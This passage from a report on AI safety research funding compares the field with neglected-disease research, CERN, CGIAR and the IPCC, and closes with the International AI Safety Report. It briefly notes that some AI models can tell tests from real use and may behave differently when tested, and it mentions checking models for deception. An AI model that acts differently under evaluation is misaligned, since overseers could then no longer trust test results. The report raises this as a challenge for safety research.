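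A larger sum is available for "middle powers", countries other than the United States and China that could influence AI. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals run with Macroscopic Ventures, offers around $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. The deadline was set for 23 October 2026, and final decisions could take eight weeks, so the call has no results yet. The funders hope these countries can use their place in the chip supply chain, evaluate models independently and help verify agreements between the great powers.

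The countries named as examples in the call are all high-income, and they include Britain and Canada, which already have strong safety research. The funders say the list isn't fixed, but the call still seems more likely to spread research among rich countries than to bring it to Kenya or Indonesia.

Smaller programmes train people closer to home. The ILINA Program in Nairobi runs fellowships for African researchers, and the Singapore AI Safety Hub gives people in the region a place to meet and work. A local fellowship avoids visa problems and helps people find collaborators nearby, but its graduates may still have to move abroad if there are no local jobs. Funders could make that less likely by paying for research posts in the same cities.

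Chinese and Western scientists also meet through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. These meetings, like the Singapore Consensus, have mostly produced statements and research agendas rather than shared experiments. A joint test on an open model would be a modest next step, since each side could run it on its own computers and compare results without sharing secrets.

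## How other public-goods research fields compare

Four other fields of research also benefit many people who didn't pay for them, and each has dealt with a problem that AI safety still has. Researchers on neglected diseases track their funding with an annual survey. European governments share the cost of CERN, a particle physics laboratory, by a formula. CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres, deliberately does most of its work in poorer countries. Climate scientists use agreed indicators and assess the evidence jointly. AI safety could copy some of these arrangements, but others depend on conditions it lacks, such as a subject of study that nobody owns.

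### Tracking money for neglected diseases

Neglected diseases mostly harm people who are too poor to be a profitable market for drug companies. They include malaria, leprosy and snakebite. The G-FINDER survey has measured spending to develop new products for these diseases for every year since 2007. Impact Global Health, a nonprofit formerly called Policy Cures Research, runs the survey.

The survey's organisers decide what to include by asking whether a disease mainly affects developing countries, whether people need new products against it, and whether the market is too weak for companies to develop them unprompted. They ask these questions about each type of product as well as each disease. For example, they dropped dengue vaccines after 2012 because commercial investment had grown strongly, but they still count dengue drugs. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) lists the eligible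 research, from basic science to studies of products already on the market. It excludes advocacy, general training and the delivery of treatment. An AI safety survey with the same rules would exclude most fellowships and policy campaigns.

Our World in Data's *Funding for technology* (2026) reports that the organisers survey both funders and developers, and put most effort into chasing large funders that don't reply. This seems to work, as Policy Cures Research (2021) found that even during the pandemic, funders behind nearly 96% of the 2018 total reported again for 2019. The organisers convert all figures to dollars and adjust them for inflation. They publish companies' spending only as a combined, anonymous total, so no company has to show its budget to competitors.

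Two rules prevent most double counting. Respondents report what they paid out in a year rather than what they promised, so a five-year grant appears as five smaller payments. Analysts also match funders' grants with recipients' receipts and credit the money to its original source. GHIT, a Japanese fund that pays for drug and vaccine research, received $47 million in 2023. If the survey counted that money both when GHIT received it and when GHIT passed it to laboratories, the total could be $47 million too high.

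Funding came to $4.17 billion in 2023. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) provided $1,827 million, or 44%, and the Gates Foundation provided $775 million, or 19%. Companies together spent $619 million, or 15%. PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa* (2026) reports a further fall of nearly $97 million in 2024, which would leave that year's total a little above $4 billion.

Repeating the survey every year lets researchers separate real growth from better reporting. Small drug and biotechnology companies reported 22% more spending in 2023 than in 2022, but only because new companies joined the survey. Among companies that took part in both years, spending fell by nearly half. The AI safety headcounts for 2022 and 2025 have the same problem, but nobody has a consistent group to compare across the two years.

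The data also show where funders cut spending while investing heavily elsewhere. The Gates Foundation and Wellcome, a British charity, have put a great deal of money into M72, a tuberculosis vaccine in late trials. Impact Global Health found that both cut their spending on other neglected diseases over the same two years. Nobody can check in the same way whether a large AI safety grant, such as the $160 million for Resolution, displaces smaller ones.

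Funding surveys let governments see how far they are from a target. Tuberculosis research received $806 million in 2023, or 16% of the $5 billion a year that countries had agreed on at the United Nations, according to TB Alliance's *Funding for TB and Neglected Disease Research Must Increase* (2025). But surveys don't oblige anyone to provide the money. Even after 17 annual reports, funding for neglected disease research in 2023 was nearly $650 million below its 2018 peak. There is also still no good measure of how much funding is enough, according to Policy Cures Research's *Neglected Disease Research and Development* (2024).

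### Sharing the cost of CERN

CERN has 25 member states, which jointly own its particle accelerators on the border between France and Switzerland. No European country wanted to pay for them alone. Each member's contribution depends on its net national income, which is roughly what its residents earn in a year, minus the wear on buildings and machines.

According to CERN's *Scale of contributions for 2011*, officials calculated each member's share by taking a weighted average of its income for the latest three years, in Swiss francs, and dividing it by the total for all members. A country with an average income of 400 billion francs, in a group with a total of 16,000 billion, would pay 2.5% of the contributions. CERN's Council revised the arrangements in December 2025, so some details may have changed.

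For 2026, Germany's share is 20.44134% and the members owe CHF 1,232,149,900 in total, according to CERN. Germany therefore pays

0.2044134 × CHF 1,232,149,900 ≈ CHF 251.9 million.

Estonia pays the least to CERN, CHF 2.1 million. Germany, Britain and France together pay 48% of contributions, so CERN also depends on a few rich countries, but the departure of any one of them would be less likely to stop its work than the loss of a dominant donor.

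CERN also uses the formula to cover shortfalls. After Russia's invasion, Ukraine, an associate member, paid CHF 500,000 less than it owed for 2022, and CERN divided the difference among the full members in proportion to their shares. At its 2026 share, Germany would pay about CHF 102,000 of a shortfall of that size. When the FTX Future Fund collapsed, no rule required other AI safety funders to replace its grants.

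Physicists anywhere can read CERN's results, so a country could benefit from the science without paying for it. Members pay partly because they also get things that outsiders don't, including a vote and contracts for their companies. CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* divides each member's share of supply contracts by its share of the budget. Germany contributes 20.44% of the budget, so if its companies won 15% of the contracts, its ratio would be 0.73. CERN calls any member below 1 "poorly balanced" and gives its companies some preference in bidding. This probably makes the science a little more expensive, but it makes the contribution much easier to defend in a national parliament.

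### CGIAR's centres in poorer countries

The Rockefeller and Ford foundations set up the first centres of what became CGIAR, including a rice institute in the Philippines in 1960 and a wheat and maize centre in Mexico in 1966. Donors created CGIAR in 1971 to fund such centres jointly. The network now has around a dozen centres, in countries such as Nigeria, Kenya, India, Peru and Sri Lanka. A few are in rich countries, including a policy institute in Washington.

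Crop research is well suited to being spread across countries because a variety that does well in one climate may fail in another, and new diseases can appear anywhere. In the late 1990s, scientists in Uganda found a strain of stem rust, a fungus, that could infect most of the world's wheat. Breeders from many countries have since sent their plants to a field station in Kenya, where the fungus is common, to test which ones resist it. Testing them in a country without the fungus would require importing it, at some risk to that country's farmers.

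This resembles the argument for testing AI safeguards in many languages, but the biological case is stronger. A fungus from Uganda behaves differently in a Kenyan field than in a Canadian greenhouse, whereas a tester can send a chatbot a Yoruba prompt from anywhere.

The returns to CGIAR seem high. *The Payoff to Investing in CGIAR Research* (Alston, Pardey and Rao, 2020) estimated about $10 of benefit for every dollar spent. A foundation that campaigns for agricultural research published the study, and most of the measured benefit comes from a few staple crops.

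Even so, CGIAR has never had secure funding. Its income roughly doubled between 2008 and 2013, to about $1 billion, and then fell back. Donors can pay into a common pool or fund a project at a particular centre. They have increasingly chosen projects, which let them show voters or trustees a result. Centres therefore compete for short grants and give less attention to long-term work such as keeping seed collections. A reform that began in 2019 tried to put the centres under common management and attract more pooled money, but several centres resisted losing their independence. In 2025 the United States closed USAID, its aid agency and one of CGIAR's largest funders, and centres had to cut projects.

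Working in poorer countries carries other risks. War drove CGIAR's dryland farming centre out of its headquarters near Aleppo, Syria, in 2012. The centre had stored duplicates of its seeds in the Arctic vault on Svalbard, and from 2015 it used them to rebuild the collection in Lebanon and Morocco.

Most of CGIAR's money comes from rich governments and the Gates Foundation, which decide what to pay for, so hosting CGIAR doesn't give countries control over its budget. Similarly, an AI safety institute in Nairobi funded only by foreign project grants would give local researchers jobs, but perhaps not much say over what they study.

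### Agreed indicators in climate science

Each year the World Meteorological Organization, a United Nations agency, reports on a short list of indicators, including surface temperature, ocean heat, sea level and the concentration of carbon dioxide. Several research groups calculate the global temperature separately and get nearly the same answer. They can compare it with the average for 1850–1900 because thermometer records go back that far.

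These indicators measure the state of the climate, not the success of climate research. The science has improved greatly since the 1980s while the planet has kept warming. Indicators for neglected diseases have a similar problem. allAfrica (2026) reports that the World Health Organization counts 63 countries that have eliminated at least one neglected tropical disease, and only ten human cases of Guinea worm in 2025. But health workers nearly eradicated Guinea worm with water filters and advice, as there is no vaccine or drug against it, so the fall in cases is a poor measure of the value of laboratory research.

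AI safety has no agreed measure of the problem. The closest thing to one would be the rate of serious failures per million uses, but outsiders can't calculate it from what companies publish.

### How the climate panel chooses its authors

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988, assesses published research but does none of its own. It reports to governments every six or seven years. Governments and accredited organisations nominate authors for each report. A group of elected scientists then picks each chapter's authors, looking first for expertise but also for a range of views, regions, genders and previous experience. The authors, who are unpaid, write several drafts, which other experts and governments review. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line.

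For its sixth assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change chose 721 experts from 2,858 nominees. They came from 90 countries, and 44% were from developing countries or economies in transition (mostly former communist states). For the seventh, now under way, it chose 664 from 3,771 nominees. They come from 111 countries, and about half are from those same two groups, which have well over 80% of the world's people, so rich countries are still heavily overrepresented. The two groups also include China, India and Brazil, which have large research systems, so the total can look balanced even though many small, poor countries have no author at all.

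Where authors trained also matters. In *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report*, Corbera, Calvet-Mir and colleagues (2016) found that American and British institutions had trained a large share of the people who wrote the fifth assessment's volume on cutting emissions. They also found that a small group of these people often wrote papers together. An author counted as Indian or Kenyan in the IPCC's statistics may therefore have learned the same methods as colleagues in London.

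Selection through governments is also vulnerable to a government ceasing to take part, as the American government did in 2025. A group of American universities nominated scientists instead, using the route for accredited organisations. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave the panel altogether. The work can continue without one government, but the panel's reports are influential largely because nearly all governments have agreed to their summaries.

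### The four fields and AI safety

| Field | Yearly funding | Largest funder's share | Agreed measure of progress | Where the work happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected diseases | $4.17 billion (2023) | NIH, 44% | New products, and cases or deaths | Mostly in rich countries |
| CERN | CHF 1.23 billion from members (2026) | Germany, 20% | Energy and number of collisions, and a statistical threshold for discoveries | One shared site, with data analysis in many countries |
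| CGIAR | Roughly $0.9 billion (early 2020s) | United States, under a quarter before its 2025 cuts | Crop yields and the area planted with new varieties | Mostly in poorer countries |
| Climate science | No agreed total; roughly CHF 10 million for the IPCC itself | No figure for the field | Temperature, sea level and other indicators of the climate | Worldwide, but mostly in rich countries and China |
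| AI safety | $0.5–1.75 billion from outside the companies (2026) | Coefficient Giving, about 55% | None | Mostly the United States, then China |

The funding figures are not strictly comparable, because the one for neglected diseases includes companies' own research and the one for AI safety doesn't. Without company money, NIH's share would rise from 44% to 51%, close to Coefficient Giving's. AI safety is therefore not unusual in depending on one funder. But one couple's fortune still supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, while NIH's comes from taxes and Congress has to approve it each year. Neither source is secure, and NIH's funding for neglected diseases had fallen for four years in a row by 2023.

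Funding for global health research doesn't necessarily go to the countries with the greatest health problems. Between 2007 and 2023, 44 high-income countries provided about two-thirds of this funding, and around 90% of that money went to their own institutions, according to Devex. The concentration of AI safety research in a few rich countries therefore looks fairly normal, since global health research is also concentrated in rich countries even though it aims to help the poor.

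### Where the comparisons fail

The few companies that own the most capable AI systems can refuse to let outsiders examine the models' internals, whereas any properly equipped laboratory can grow malaria parasites, which nobody owns. Companies also hold patents on promising drugs, but regulators can demand trial results before a company may sell one. In most countries, AI safety researchers have no equally strong disclosure rule to rely on.

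AI models also change much faster than the subjects of these other fields. Protons don't change, and a rice variety can stay in use for decades, but a company may replace an AI model within months, before an outside team has finished studying it. If AI reports followed the IPCC's schedule, much of each one would describe systems no longer in use. Some knowledge lasts longer, such as how to check whether a model is deceptive, but researchers have to retest it on every new generation of models.

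Finally, an AI model may behave differently because it is being tested. Some models can already tell tests from real use fairly well. Malaria parasites evolve resistance to drugs, but they can't recognise a clinical trial and change their behaviour until it ends. This difference undermines any plan to copy climate science's indicators directly, because temperatures don't change in response to being measured.

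### What AI safety could copy

A common funding survey would be the easiest arrangement to copy, since none of these three differences affects it. Funders would report payments each year under a few fixed headings, such as technical research, policy and training. This would avoid the errors that multi-year grants and regranting cause in present totals. Because people disagree about definitions, the survey could report both a narrow and a broad total.

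A survey of AI safety funding could also follow G-FINDER, which stopped counting dengue vaccines once there was a market for them. The survey could drop a type of safeguard, such as a basic filter for abusive language, once customers will pay for it. This would make the figures more useful to philanthropists, though people would argue about where to draw the line.

Including frontier developers would be harder. G-FINDER's anonymous total hides what each drug company spends because many companies take part. If only three AI companies reported and their total was $900 million, one that had spent $400 million would know that its two rivals had spent $500 million between them. An independent body might have to publish wide ranges instead of exact sums. Companies could also refuse to report, though refusing would be awkward for those that present themselves as safety-first.

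The survey should not be difficult to fund. The Gates Foundation pays for G-FINDER, and Coefficient Giving has already given Impact Global Health core funding. Ideally, several funders would share the cost, because the survey's staff might hesitate to criticise the largest funder in their data if they depended on its money.

Countries could in principle use CERN's formula to fund joint testing by their AI safety institutes. The British, American and Canadian institutes have about $105 million a year between them, of which Britain provides roughly $88 million and the United States $10 million. If the three countries split the same sum by the size of their economies, the United States would pay about $87 million, Britain about $11 million and Canada the rest. A voluntary agreement is unlikely because the United States would have to pay nearly nine times as much as it does now, even though it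 hosts most of the AI companies and needs the other countries least.

Gilead, an American drug company, gave six high-volume manufacturers royalty-free licences for an HIV prevention drug before regulators had approved it, so that cheap versions could reach poorer countries quickly. An AI company could similarly help the least careful developers by letting competitors use its safeguards for free. It would give up less than Gilead did if the safeguards were never a reason to buy its model, but competitors would still have to install them.

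### A "CERN for AI"

People have used the phrase "CERN for AI" for very different plans. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, called for an international laboratory on the CERN model in a 2017 New York Times article because he thought neither companies nor small academic groups could make the next advances alone. The European Commission used the comparison in February 2025 for a €20 billion plan to build very large computing centres. The plan was mainly meant to help European researchers and companies develop advanced models, so it was closer to industrial policy than to safety research.

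*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considers a version devoted to safety. Governments would give a joint project computing power, engineers and access to advanced models, so that researchers could run experiments that no university can afford. The paper also raises two of the best objections. Companies may not want to share their models, partly because sharing makes theft easier, and the project could draw safety researchers away from the companies where their work has the most direct effect.

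Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) go much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposing a single international laboratory to develop the most advanced AI and a ban on such work everywhere else. This would end the race between companies if every major country enforced the ban. It would also give one institution enormous power, and governments that don't trust each other would have to agree on who ran it. CERN didn't need a ban because nobody else was trying to build similar accelerators for profit.

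Cost is a problem for any CERN-style laboratory that trains its own frontier models. CERN's members pay about $1.5 billion a year, which would have covered less than two months of Anthropic's estimated spending on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. A laboratory that studied existing open models could operate on far less. A budget of $1.5 billion a year would be about three times the low estimate of all outside AI safety funding for 2026.

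Secrecy may be the biggest difference between CERN and a shared AI safety laboratory. CERN's founding convention bars work for military purposes and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. That openness helped governments on both sides of the Cold War to let their physicists cooperate, though CERN ended its agreements with Russia in November 2024. A safety laboratory would sometimes find ways to get round safeguards or use a model to make weapons, and it couldn't publish them. It would need security rules, and members would probably argue about which countries' staff could see what. A centre limited to open models and methods that are safe to publish would keep most of what makes CERN work, but it couldn't study the unreleased models that worry many safety researchers most.

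### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the nearest thing AI has to an IPCC report. Governments agreed to commission it at a summit in Britain in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the British AI Security Institute provides staff support. The first full edition, in January 2025, had 96 expert contributors. Its advisory panel had members nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

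The International AI Safety Report follows the IPCC in summarising existing evidence for governments without recommending policies. It omits the IPCC's slowest step, government approval of the text. Governments can comment through the panel, but the chair and writers decide what the report says. A second edition therefore appeared about a year after the first, with two short updates in between. The drawback is that a government can ignore a finding without contradicting anything it signed.

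Some objections to a joint assessment concern the evidence. The physical science volume of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report cited more than 14,000 works, most of them peer-reviewed. Much of the evidence on advanced AI comes from preprints and from companies' reports on their own products, with results that outsiders often can't reproduce. A joint assessment can describe this problem but can't supply the missing data. An official summary could also make a young field look more settled than it is, although describing disagreements openly can reduce that risk.

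The International AI Safety Report chooses its writers in a less balanced way than the IPCC does. American and British organisations employ about two-thirds of the 2026 edition's writers. A small team whose members know each other can work quickly, and the advisory panel is much more international, but the writers have the most influence over which evidence is included. The International AI Safety Report could add open nominations and a published limit on writers from any one country without giving governments a veto.

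In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI with 40 members, who serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, which spreads influence far more widely than the Bengio report does. But the panel also covers the benefits and social effects of AI, so only part of its work will concern safety.
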